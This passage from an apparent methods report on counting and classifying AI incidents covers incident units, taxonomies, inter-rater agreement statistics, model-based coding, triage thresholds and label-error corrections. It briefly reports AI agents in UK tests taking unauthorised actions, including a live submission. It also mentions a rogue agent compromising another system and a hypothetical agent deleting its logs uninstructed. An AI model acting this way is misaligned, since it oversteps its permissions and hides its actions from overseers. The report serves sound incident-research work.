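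The UK tests produced one episode, 10 runs with unauthorised activity and 19 unauthorised actions. The number of runs is the most useful for research because it can be given as a share of the total, 10 of 122 or about 8%. Someone who has to notify the people affected would need the 19 actions. Eurasia Review warns that the 8% is not a failure rate for commercial products, since the testers allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to test the limits of what the agents could do.

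Databases sometimes combine many events in one record. The OECD Monitor, for example, has a single entry for the Observatory's report of more than 300 events. According to the report, the July figure was nearly double June's, but a researcher counting the Monitor's entries would see only one more incident. The entry's labels are also hard to interpret, because no single set of labels could describe 300 different events. The entry lists the types of harm as "public interest" and "psychological", while its AI-generated explanation mentions cyberattacks on individuals and disruption of digital infrastructure. If the Monitor also has separate entries for some of these events, anyone who adds up the events will count those twice.

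The entries about chatbots and self-harm have the same problem on a larger scale. Mengesha and colleagues based their estimate of 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations on 12 entries for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were composite narratives, which describe many cases together. Two of the composite narratives, including an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, account for almost the whole estimate. The six individual cases, which include the most thoroughly documented tragedies, barely affect the total.

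Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD Monitor for similar cases and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, three individual cases remained, with a harm count of four. The answer to "how many in 2025?" could therefore be 3, 12, 77 or 110,025, depending on the database and the unit.

The AI Incident Database partly solves this problem with "variants", which McGregor and colleagues define as incidents that have the same causes as a known incident, produce similar harms and involve the same AI systems. If a chatbot gives thousands of people the same dangerous advice, editors can record one incident and attach the other cases to it. This keeps the list of incidents readable and preserves the details, which developers can use to build safety tests. The 20 visa applications would probably be one incident with 19 variants.

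But an editor has to know what caused an incident to recognise it as a variant. Paeth and colleagues describe reports of car crashes that involve the same model of vehicle but lack the technical details needed to tell one failure from another, such as braking for no reason or misreading a sign. The database may have only one entry for such cases, as it does for a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. "The same system" is also an unreliable condition when a developer updates its model every few weeks.

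Deciding when an incident begins and ends causes similar trouble. The database gives a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, its own number because there was enough reporting on that event, but it gives a whole Russian disinformation campaign in Latin America a single number. Sidhu and colleagues list how to define an incident's beginning and end, and how to count repeated failures, among the field's open problems. In the hiring case, a coder could date the incident from the employer's purchase of the software, the first rejection of an applicant or the first complaint. A database can record all three dates, but a chart of incidents per year has to use one of them consistently.

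Researchers can avoid some of these problems by writing down their question before they count. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe) for asking how many risk events occur per period among subjects with a given opportunity for harm. For the visa case, the question could be, "Among test runs in which a model had to fill in a practice form, how many led to a submission on a live site each month?" Writing the question this way shows that a number is missing, because the public accounts report 20 applications but not the number of runs. The template also helps researchers detect definitions that are too narrow. If a search finds many cases that meet some of the conditions but hardly any that meet all of them, the researcher should probably relax one.

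The safest practice is to record the smallest unit that the evidence supports and group the records afterwards, because records are easier to combine than to split. A researcher can combine 20 applications into one incident in seconds, but splitting one vague entry into 300 events requires finding the original reports, which may no longer exist.

### One label or several?

Categories are mutually exclusive if no case fits two of them, and exhaustive if every case fits at least one. Together, these properties make statistics easier because the categories' shares add up to 100%. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether incident taxonomies can have both without becoming too coarse to be informative.

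A usable taxonomy probably can't be both exhaustive and mutually exclusive. Adding "other" makes any list exhaustive, but researchers learn little if half the cases end up there. Making categories exclusive is harder because harms often occur together. For example, an applicant rejected by biased software is treated unequally and may also lose income. MIT's harm scale has 13 types of harm, and an incident can involve any combination of them. A list with no overlaps would need 2¹³, or 8,192, categories to cover every combination, including no harm. A coder can record the same information by answering 13 yes-or-no questions.

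Exclusive categories work well within a single dimension if only one answer can be true. For example, an action can be classified as directed by the operator, directed by an attacker, or uninstructed, with "unknown" for the rest. Even these categories can fail when applied to a whole incident rather than to each action. If an attacker's hidden text tells an agent to copy a file, and the agent then deletes its logs without being told to, the incident is both attacker-directed and uninstructed, although each action fits only one category.

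Some categories overlap by design. The National Law Review notes that an event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, as when a rogue agent compromises another company's system. Making a coder choose one would hide either that the agent departed from its task or that it broke into the system. The same problem arises wherever two answers can be true and someone needs both. A single choice makes sense when the label is used to make one decision, such as whether to wake a director.

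Percentages are easier to misread when a case can have several labels. In the first trial of GMF, the taxonomy of technical causes, coders gave 41 incidents an average of 3.8 causes each, or about 156 labels in total. If 20 of those labels had been "limited training data", that cause would have appeared in 49% of incidents but made up only 13% of labels. Anyone charting such data has to specify whether the percentages are of incidents or of labels.

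Coders also need a way to record that a question doesn't apply. In GMF, coders identify the technical fault that led to the harm, but a deepfake can do damage because the software worked as intended. "Unknown" would wrongly suggest there was a fault to find, so "not applicable" should be a separate answer.

Coders may also apply every label that seems possible, especially when a report is vague. GMF's rule that each label needs a supporting passage from the report is a good safeguard, because it gives coders a reason to omit labels they cannot support.

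## How well do people and language models agree when they classify incidents?

Two people can apply the same seemingly precise definition to a case and choose different labels. To measure how well people agree, known as inter-rater reliability, researchers have at least two coders label the same cases independently and then compare the labels. Researchers who measured it for AI incidents mostly used small samples, and they used different statistics, so a score of 0.71 in one study may mean something quite different from 0.71 in another.

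### Correcting for chance

Suppose two coders read the same 100 incident reports and decide which ones a hospital has to report to a regulator:

| | B: reportable | B: not reportable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reportable | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| A: not reportable | 3 | 88 | 91 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 cases, which sounds excellent. But almost everything in the pile is "not reportable", so two people who labelled at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

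κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, here 0.92. Pe is the agreement the coders would reach if they assigned labels at random but each used every label as often as before. They would both choose "reportable" in 0.09 × 0.07 = 0.6% of cases and "not reportable" in 0.91 × 0.93 = 84.6%, so Pe is about 0.853. Kappa is 0.067 ÷ 0.147, or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

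With only 100 cases, this estimate is very uncertain. A rough standard error is √(Po × (1 − Po) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − Pe), which comes to 0.18 and gives a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.82. The coders' agreement could be anywhere from barely better than chance to very good. To narrow the interval to 0.1 on either side of the estimate, they would need to label about 1,300 cases of the same kind.

Agreement on positive cases is easier to interpret. Coder A labelled nine cases "reportable" and coder B labelled seven, making 16 labels in total. Both coders chose the label for the same four cases, which account for eight of the 16 labels, so agreement on positive cases is 50%. The same calculation for "not reportable" gives 96%. The 50% figure is the relevant one for judging whether these two people can recognise a reportable incident.

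If the coders instead both call 46 cases reportable and 46 not, and disagree on the other eight, with each coder alone calling four of them reportable, raw agreement is again 92%, but kappa is 0.84 and agreement on positive cases is 92%. Chance alone would now produce 50% agreement, so the coders could gain another 50 percentage points, and they lose 8 of those through their eight disagreements. In the first example, chance agreement was 85%, so eight disagreements lost them more than half of the remaining 15 points. In that example, a coder who marked every case "not reportable" without reading any would have agreed with A 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

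Kappa can fall when a category is rare, even if the coders are just as skilled. Suppose each coder recognises 90% of the reportable cases and correctly marks 96% of the others as not reportable, and they make their mistakes independently. Kappa is about 0.74 if half of the cases are reportable, but about 0.46 if only 5% are. Researchers who add reportable cases to a test sample, which is often sensible when such cases are scarce, will get a higher kappa than the same coders would get in daily work.

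For a rare category, researchers should publish the whole table of counts, because readers can calculate the other agreement statistics from it. If the table doesn't fit, they should report agreement on positive and negative cases separately, and kappa with its interval. They should also explain how they chose the sample. For a taxonomy with twenty categories, they should report these figures for each category, since average agreement can be acceptable even when agreement on one category is close to chance.

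### Severity levels, several coders and missing labels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a severity scale this is too crude, because a coder who rates a death "severe" is much closer to one who rates it "moderate" than to one who rates it "minor". Weighted kappa counts larger gaps as worse:

κw = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weights count a two-level disagreement twice as much as a one-level disagreement, and squared weights count it four times as much. Suppose two coders rate 100 incidents. They agree on 40 minor, 20 moderate and 10 severe cases. They split between minor and moderate on 16, between moderate and severe on 12, and between minor and severe on 2, and each coder gives the higher rating in half of each kind of split. Ordinary kappa is 0.51, linear kappa 0.59 and squared kappa 0.68. Because the same labels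 produce all three values, a weighted kappa means little unless the researchers name the weights. Both kinds of weight also assume that minor and moderate are as far apart as moderate and severe, which an ordered scale doesn't guarantee.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − Do ÷ De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of coders, even if some of them skipped cases, and can count close ratings on an ordered scale as partial agreement. It calculates chance disagreement from everyone's labels pooled together, instead of from each coder's label frequencies separately. With two coders and no missing labels, this usually makes little difference, and alpha for the 100 reports above is also about 0.46.

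Alpha can be calculated even when some labels are missing, but researchers can misuse this. A coder who enters "unknown" because a report doesn't give the cause has given an answer, and another coder may disagree with it. A researcher who treats "unknown" as missing removes many of the hardest cases from the comparison and will probably get a higher alpha.

### How far human coders agree

CSET's coders disagreed even with detailed definitions and a fixed order of questions. Paeth and colleagues report that repeated changes to the definitions, examples and procedure reduced the variation but could not remove it, partly because coders bring different cultural and personal experience to a case. Intangible harm was especially difficult to classify because coders often could not tell whether it had happened or only might have. The paper gives no figure for agreement, so it is unclear how much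 variation remained.

The largest test with human coders comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,331 incidents involving minors, mostly from the OECD Monitor. Two members of the team separately labelled a random sample of 150 before discussing disagreements. Alpha was 0.73 for harm category and 0.67 for failure mode, meaning how the system or the people around it went wrong. Kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag marking cases where reports could not confirm the harm and coders had to consider a plausible worst case.

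Under Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat every finding about failure modes as provisional. These thresholds are conventions and don't reflect the consequences of a wrong label.

The coders disagreed most about closely related failure modes, such as whether a system had broken the norms of its setting or its operator had failed to follow the rules, and whether a user's conduct was improper or malicious. Another team might therefore easily get a different number for broken contextual norms, the most common failure mode with 398 incidents. The study's broader conclusion is that harm to children is linked more often to deployment, governance and misuse than to defects in the model. This conclusion is more reliable, because moving a case from "norms" to "governance"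 doesn't change it.

Both coders belonged to the team that wrote the codebook, so they probably shared an understanding that the written rules don't fully convey. Outsiders with only the codebook might agree less often. The team settled all its disagreements by discussion, which may well have improved the final labels. But the reliability figures measure agreement before that discussion, and nobody has measured whether a second pair of coders would arrive at the same final labels.

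Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, tested a taxonomy for attacks on AI systems that later became the basis of a standard at ETSI, a European standards body. After a first round on 16 incidents led them to rewrite some questions, three of them labelled five more. Coders could attach several open-ended tags to a case, so the team measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags two coders share divided by the number of different tags they used between them. If one coder tags the hospital overdose "wrong dose", "injury" and "no human check", and another tags it "wrong dose", "injury" and "unit error", they share two of four tags, so the index is 0.5.

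The Jaccard index averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. Bieringer and colleagues call this good agreement, but it is not comparable with an alpha of 0.71 because the Jaccard index does not correct for chance. Tags that fit nearly every case would raise it. The three coders also classified only five incidents, and they had helped design the taxonomy. Their disagreements, which were mainly about harm, may be the most useful result. Two of the coders knew much less about harm classification than the third, and the team concluded that the field needed written guidance.

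Perfect agreement on a small sample can be just as hard to interpret. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures of AI systems into six classes, including infrastructure, integration and safety. Bajaj and an outside engineer, who had seen only the definitions and the incident descriptions, labelled 20 incidents and agreed on all of them (kappa = 1.00). Bajaj regards this as strong evidence that the classes are unambiguous.

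If two coders agree on 20 cases out of 20, an exact calculation shows that their true rate of agreement could still be as low as 83%. The rough formula for the standard error misses this uncertainty because it gives zero here. Given the 21% agreement expected by chance in this sample, a rate of 83% would put kappa at about 0.79. That would still be good, so the small sample is not the main weakness.

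The choice of coder and cases matters more. The engineer had written a related paper on failures of AI systems, which Bajaj cites and discloses, so the two may have learned to think about failures in the same way. In two of the cases, a chatbot had invented legal advice or citations. Each could count as a fault of the model or as a compliance failure, and both coders chose compliance. They may have agreed because they followed the definitions or because they shared a habit. The sample also covered only five of the six classes, since the dataset has no real incidents in the sixth. In a better test, several people who had never worked on the subject would classify unselected news reports.

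### Why agreement differs between categories

A single score for a whole taxonomy can conceal large differences. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, did not classify incidents, but the study shows these differences unusually clearly. Three language models judged 1,200 chatbot answers to patients' questions. For each answer they decided whether it contained any of six kinds of risky language and how severe the harm could be if the patient acted on it. Alpha for severity was:

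| Kind of risky language | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Stating a dose | 0.71 |
| Telling the patient how urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Warning against combining two drugs | 0.62 |
| Telling the patient to start, stop or change a treatment | 0.53 |
| Making a medical claim with too much confidence | 0.31 |
| Advising on a high-alert drug, such as insulin | 0.19 |

The overall risk rating had an alpha of 0.48, which doesn't reflect the level of agreement on either doses or high-alert drugs. Doshi's explanation for the pattern is that a judge can point to a dose's number and unit, while the last two categories need clinical judgement.

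That is plausible, but those two categories have fairly mechanical definitions. High-alert drugs come from a published list. A claim counts as overconfident only if no approved hedge, such as "may" or "possibly", appears in the same or the next sentence. The judges still disagreed about whether the categories were present at all, so a precise rule is not enough if coders apply it unevenly. Rarity may also have lowered agreement. If few answers gave advice on high-alert drugs, alpha would be low for the same reason that kappa was low for the 100 hospital reports. Separate agreement figures for positive cases would show how much rarity contributed.

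This suggests testing the incident categories that people most want to use before the easy ones. Coders can probably agree on a country or an industry without much training. "Serious", "intentional" and "lost control" are probably harder to agree on, as overconfidence is, and high average agreement across all fields is weak evidence that coders agree on these three.

### Language models as coders

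The most direct comparison on AI incidents comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who wanted a model to search the AI Incident Database for particular kinds of harm. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and by now rather old model, decide whether each incident involved the right subject and the right harmful event. It could answer true, false or indeterminate to each question, and an incident was a full match only if both answers were true. Three people checked a sample on injuries involving autonomous vehicles, and four checked one on chatbots. The table gives the average kappa between pairs of coders:

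| Topic | Decision | Human with human | Model with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | Subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Autonomous vehicles | Harmful event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Autonomous vehicles | Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots | Subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots | Harmful event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots | Full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On full matches, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. This can happen if a model gives typical answers while each person has a few quirks. But three coders form only three pairs, and four form six, so Mengesha and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and do not claim the model is equivalent to a person. One model-human pair had a kappa of exactly 1.0, and the researchers suspect the person may have seen the model's labels. Without that pair, the model's average kappa for chatbots falls from 0.81 to about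 0.75.

The model did much worse than people at identifying harmful events involving vehicles, although it did well on full matches for the same topic. This is probably because "false" and "indeterminate" are different answers to a single question, but neither makes a full match. The model had instructions to prefer "indeterminate" when in doubt. If it used that answer where people chose "false", the disagreement would lower kappa for that question without affecting full matches. The disagreement matters more to a researcher who wants to know which cases are uncertain than to one who is counting full matches.

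The sample also had a much higher share of full matches than the database, because the researchers took up to a fixed number each of full matches, partial matches and non-matches from the model's results. Full matches are rare in ordinary use, and only 14 were found for the question about chatbots and self-harm across 2024 and 2025. Kappa across the whole database would therefore probably be lower than in the test, even if the model were equally accurate.

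Bieringer and colleagues got a less encouraging result with ChatGPT, whose average overlap with the human coders was about 0.55, compared with 0.71 between the human coders themselves. They concluded that language models should be used only to support human coders. They ran this test before late 2025, and newer models may do better, but showing that would require a new comparison on the same categories, even if a developer claims its model is more capable.

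The clearest advantage of language models is speed. A model can label a whole database in a day, far faster than CSET's teams worked, and relabel it whenever the codebook changes. Models also don't get tired or become stricter over the course of a week. When its randomness setting is near zero, as in both Doshi's and Mengesha's studies, a model will usually give the same answer to the same text. Researchers still need to measure how often it does so, which Mengesha and colleagues could not do because they ran their model only once.

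A consistent model repeats its mistakes, and adding more models may not help much if they make the same ones. Suppose three coders answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree in 68% of cases, and the majority is right in about 90%. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree in every case, but the majority is right in only 80%. Language models may well share mistakes because they learn from similar text and receive the same codebook and news story.

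*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* reports how accurately a panel of three models from different developers classified records of security flaws and AI harms. Lambros and Wilson (2026) help lead the project at OWASP, a software security organisation, that ranks the security risks of applications built on language models. The models voted on 6,639 records, using 20 categories and "out of scope", and people then checked some of the labels. The panel was right 93% of the time when it chose "prompt injection", but only 13% of the time when it chose "vector and embedding weaknesses", which concern the numerical representations that AI systems use to search documents. The models often confused these weaknesses with tampering with training data.

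The panel also labelled 46 incidents involving AI agents that another group had classified independently. It reproduced only about 12 of that group's labels (26%). This is weak support for using the panel to classify agent incidents, though Lambros and Wilson describe it as modest corroboration.

Votes can still help decide which cases people should read. Lambros and Wilson separate records by whether all three models agreed, two agreed, or each chose a different answer. A database with little staff time could have people review all the cases with three different answers and a random sample of the unanimous ones. The sample is essential because mistakes that all the models share appear only among the unanimous cases.

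Reports with little detail limit how well both people and models can classify incidents, and a model may receive even less information than a human coder would. By default, Mengesha and colleagues' model saw only an incident's title, its description, and the names of the alleged developer, deployer and victims. A person who needs more can look for a court filing or a second article, but a model can do this only if someone gives it the means. The type of source also matters. All the direct checks of the OWASP panel's precision used entries from vulnerability databases, which read like engineering notes, so its accuracy on the 342 records based on news reports is unknown.

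Evidence of agreement between people and models matters most for MIT's AI Incident Tracker, because a model assigns all its labels. MIT's pilot comparison of June 2026 used two expert reviewers, and a full validation article does not seem to have followed. With only one pair of reviewers, the pilot gives a single estimate of how well people agree. Until MIT publishes agreement for each type of harm and each severity level, researchers who use the tracker should double-code a sample of the incidents their conclusions depend on.

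### Agreement and validity

When a question has one right answer, two coders who disagree can't both be right, but two who agree can both be wrong. Agreement statistics also can't measure validity, which is whether a category captures what its users think it does. For example, two coders could sort incidents by the first letter of the developer's name and get a kappa of 1.00 without learning anything about safety.

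Coders will also agree when they rely on the same inaccurate source. Suppose a newspaper reports that a hospital's AI assistant recommended ten times the right dose, but in fact a nurse had entered the wrong weight for the patient. Every coder who relies on the article will record a malfunction. Adding more coders would make the mistake look better established, but checking the hospital's log would correct it.

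A clear rule can lead coders to agree on labels that leave out what a researcher is looking for. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. They code harm by the reported outcome, so they label the harm to him as physical and record his emotional dependence only under the failure mode. Trained coders could apply this rule consistently, but someone who used the harm labels alone to count children whom chatbots had harmed psychologically would miss one of the gravest cases.

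To test validity, researchers have to compare labels with something outside the coding process. They could compare causes coded from early press reports with the findings of later official investigations, or check severity labels against medical records or court awards. Careful expert labels are a weaker substitute, but often the only practical one. In the OWASP study, a reviewer read 1,200 incidents and recorded a judgement on each before seeing the models' votes, so the votes couldn't influence that first judgement. The reviewer then saw the votes and made a final decision, which the votes may have influenced. Publishing both judgements would show how often the reviewer changed a label to match the models.

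Lambros and Wilson also compared two rankings of risks, one based on importance scores from about 29 practitioners and the other on the number of recorded incidents, adjusted for the models' errors. Kappa between the rankings was about 0.20, with a 90% interval that included zero. The practitioners judged importance rather than labelling incidents, while the database reflects how often people report a problem, so the low kappa does not mean that coders disagreed about incidents. A flaw that rarely occurs but can expose every customer's records may deserve a high rank for importance and a low one for frequency, so the rankings could both be right even if kappa were close to zero.

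## What do classification errors cost in triage and in research?

The harm from a wrong label depends on how people use the label. In triage, one mistake can leave a patient in danger, while in research, a small change in how often coders make mistakes can create a false trend.

### When to escalate a doubtful case

Suppose the safety officer at the invented hospital receives a report of an odd dose and thinks there is a probability *p* that the case is serious. If she escalates a harmless case, she wastes staff time and interrupts care, at a cost F. If she fails to escalate a serious one, the cost is M, the harm that escalation would have prevented, less the cost of responding. The expected cost of a needless escalation is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of a miss is p × M. She should escalate when the first is smaller:

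(1 − p) × F < p × M, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, a triager should escalate any case whose chance of being harmful is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. That includes a case she thinks is 97% likely to be harmless. Many of her escalations will turn out to be needless, but that doesn't mean she judged them badly.

M can be small even when the harm is severe. If the patient has already died and staff have switched off the assistant in every ward, waking the director at 3 a.m. may prevent no further harm. The call could be more useful in a less serious case where the assistant is still recommending doses.

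Doctors also use this rule in reverse, to work out how much worse people consider one mistake than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A response team can check its own decisions this way. If it escalates only cases it thinks are at least 20% likely to be serious, it is treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, which would be hard to defend for a case that might involve a biological weapon.

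The team doesn't need to know exactly how much worse it is to miss a serious case than to escalate a harmless one. If it is 20 times worse, the threshold for escalating is about a 5% chance that the case is serious, and if it is 100 times worse, the threshold is about 1%. Telling a 1% case from a 5% case in the middle of the night is harder. The team can do some of this work in advance by checking past reports. If more than 2% of those with a particular warning sign turned out to be serious, staff can escalate every new report with that sign without estimating a probability.

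### Limited staff and too many alerts

The 2% threshold applies only if somebody is free to investigate every escalated case. If staff are scarce, each investigation displaces other useful work. Suppose a needless escalation loses 1 unit of value, a miss loses 50, and the displaced work is worth 5. If p is the probability that a case needs escalation, the officer should escalate only when 50p is greater than (1 − p) + 5, so the threshold rises to 6 ÷ 51, or about 12%.

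When cases take different amounts of time, the team should rank them by expected benefit per hour. Using the same values for misses and needless escalations, a case with a 30% chance of being serious has an expected benefit of 50 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 14.3 units. If it takes ten hours, that is 1.4 units an hour. A case with a 10% chance has an expected benefit of 4.1 units, but if it takes two hours, that is 2.1 units an hour, so it should come first. The team should record the cases it never reaches as "not investigated". If it records them as "not serious", a researcher will later treat them as evidence of safety, when the team just lacked the staff to investigate them.

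A lower threshold also produces more alerts, and people may respond to each one less carefully. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient, but the number of patients they saw made no clear difference.

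This is only indirect evidence about misses, since clinicians are often right to dismiss a reminder. Ancker and colleagues also cite a review that found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. The evidence in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* is more worrying. Of the 48 studies of alerts it covers, 30 reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms that could have signalled a patient's decline.

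Misses can also rise because serious cases become rarer among the alerts. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people mostly start to demand more evidence before they report a target, rather than becoming worse at seeing it. Earlier studies found the same pattern in professionals such as radiologists.

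The effect seems to depend heavily on feedback. In several studies it appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to include more borderline cases in the rare category. Reading incident reports differs from searching images, but an officer who hears every morning that last night's alerts were harmless is getting the kind of feedback that seems to make people too reluctant to raise the alarm.

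A lower threshold for escalation can catch fewer serious cases if the extra reports tire reviewers. Suppose ten reports in a thousand are serious. With a high threshold, staff escalate 50 reports, including eight of the ten, and reviewers recognise 90% of those eight, or about seven. With a low threshold, staff escalate 300 reports, including all ten, but tired reviewers recognise only 60% of the ten, or six. Grouping repeated alerts about the same fault would probably be a better way to reduce reviewers' workload than raising the threshold.

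### How wrong labels distort trends

Researchers describe a coder's errors with two numbers. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true cases that the coder labels correctly, and specificity (Sp) is the share of all other cases that the coder correctly leaves out. If *p* is the true share of cases in a category, the share that the coder reports is:

observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first part counts true cases that the coder found, and the second counts false alarms. Suppose sensitivity is 0.90, specificity is 0.95, and the true share of incidents that involve loss of control doubles from 2% to 4% from one year to the next. The observed share rises only from 6.7% to 8.4%. False alarms make up 4.9 of the 6.7 percentage points in the first year, so the doubling appears as a much smaller relative increase.

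A researcher who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to labels from language models:

true rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

For the first year this gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 2%, and for the second (0.084 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 4%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity that the researcher assumes:

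| Assumed specificity | Corrected first year | Corrected second year | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | Below zero | 1.7% | Meaningless |
| 0.94 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 3.4-fold |
| 0.95 (true value) | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2-fold |
| 0.96 | 3.1% | 5.1% | 1.6-fold |

A researcher would have to check about 1,800 cases that do not belong in the category to estimate a specificity of 0.95 to within one percentage point. The increase in percentage points is much more reliable than the growth factor. It is about two points in every row, because the false alarms in the two years largely cancel out when the researcher subtracts one year from the other. With imperfect labels, "up by two percentage points" is therefore a safer claim than "doubled".

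The errors cancel out only if the error rates stay the same. If the true share stayed at 2% but specificity fell from 0.95 to 0.93, perhaps because the database switched to a new language model, the observed share would rise from 6.7% to 8.7%, which is more than it would rise if the true share doubled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also assumes constant error rates when it applies one set of rates to different kinds of comparison, and describes this assumption as plausible but untested. A database that changes its model should relabel the old cases too.

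Correcting an estimate for classification errors matters much more when the category is rare. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used an automated classifier to look for vulnerabilities in add-on skills for AI agents. False positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out, so correction raised the estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5%. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model flagged signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of 2,977 British police logs, and correction reduced this to 22.9%. But *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates that if only 0.1% of items belong in a category, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the items given that label don't belong there. Most of the gravest AI incidents are probably at least that rare in any large collection of reports.

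When a language-model judge has low sensitivity, a result near zero is very weak evidence that faults are rare. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) found only about a fifth of the kinds of fault it should have found, and it flagged nothing in one set of conversations.

Researchers can also get the error rates wrong if they sample flagged and unflagged reports at different rates and don't correct for it. Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 reports, and people check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. They find 80 true cases among the flagged reports and 2 among the unflagged. The model caught 80 of these 82 cases, so its sensitivity looks like 98%. But each flagged report in the sample represents 5 in the whole collection, and each unflagged one represents 95. The model therefore caught about 400 true cases and missed about 190, so its sensitivity is about 68%.

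### How triage skews research data

Researchers who see only the cases that triage selected can misjudge how common a cause is, even if every label is correct. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 reports, and 100 of them involve a confusion between pounds and kilograms. Triage staff escalate 60 of these for investigation, because wrong weights are easy to spot, and 90 of the other 900. The confusion then accounts for 40% of the investigated cases but only 10% of all reports.

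The bias also changes whenever triage does. If staff learn to recognise the problem and escalate 90% of X cases the next year, X will make up half of the investigated cases, although it is no more common than before. Someone who plots only investigated cases would mistake better triage for a growing danger.

Selection can even reverse the apparent effect of a cause. Suppose that 10% of the 1,000 reports involve severe harm, whether or not they have cause X, and that staff escalate every report with cause X or severe harm. Among the escalated reports, 10% of those with cause X involve severe harm, compared with 100% of those without it. X looks like a cause of unusually mild incidents only because the investigators never saw the mild incidents with other causes.

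Mengesha and colleagues looked at data on cyberattacks collected by the telecommunications company Verizon. Confirmed data breaches made up about 87% of the recorded security incidents at large financial firms in one year and 96% in the next. In the financial sector as a whole, the shares were 28% and 34%. Mengesha and colleagues think large firms probably handle minor incidents themselves and call in outside investigators, who contribute to Verizon's data, mainly when there has been a breach.

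If a researcher knew each case's chance of being investigated, she could correct for the selection. In the example with 1,000 reports, dividing the 60 X cases by 0.6 and the 90 others by 0.1 gives the original 100 and 900. But nobody knows the causes of the cases that were not investigated, so she needs investigators to examine a random sample of those too.

### Why correct labels still don't give rates

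Even a complete and correctly labelled list of incidents gives only the numerator of an incident rate. The denominator, exposure, is often unknown. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, contrasts driverless cars, whose miles companies can count, with deepfakes, which have no agreed unit of exposure. Santoro, who advised on the project behind Mengesha and colleagues' method, adds that almost every large American employer uses software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

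Santoro lists three possible denominators in health care: model outputs, clinical decisions in which a person responds to the model's recommendation, and patient encounters in which the system is active. The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. When recorded overdoses at the invented hospital doubled from four to eight, the rate per suggestion fell, because the assistant made three times as many suggestions. Suppose the hospital treated 20,000 patients each year, and the extra suggestions came from an update that made the assistant recalculate doses more often. Overdoses per 100,000 patients then rose from 20 to 40. The rate per patient is clearly more relevant to patients.

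### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues developed their method for cases in which nobody has directly measured either the harm or the exposure used to calculate the rate. The analyst first writes a question using their SORT template, then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement, such as compulsory crash reports. If there is none, she combines partial sources, and if those are too weak, she asks experts for a plausible range. She can be no more confident in the result than in the weaker of the two estimates.

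If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per unit of exposure is rising. The two trends together give one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: targeted protection |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: close monitoring | Receding: continue as before |

"Escalating" here describes a trend, not passing a case to someone senior. If the analyst cannot establish one of the trends, she calls the question unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues did this for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, because attackers don't announce their attempts and firms seldom report the ones that fail. The method works much better for accidents than for deliberate harm.

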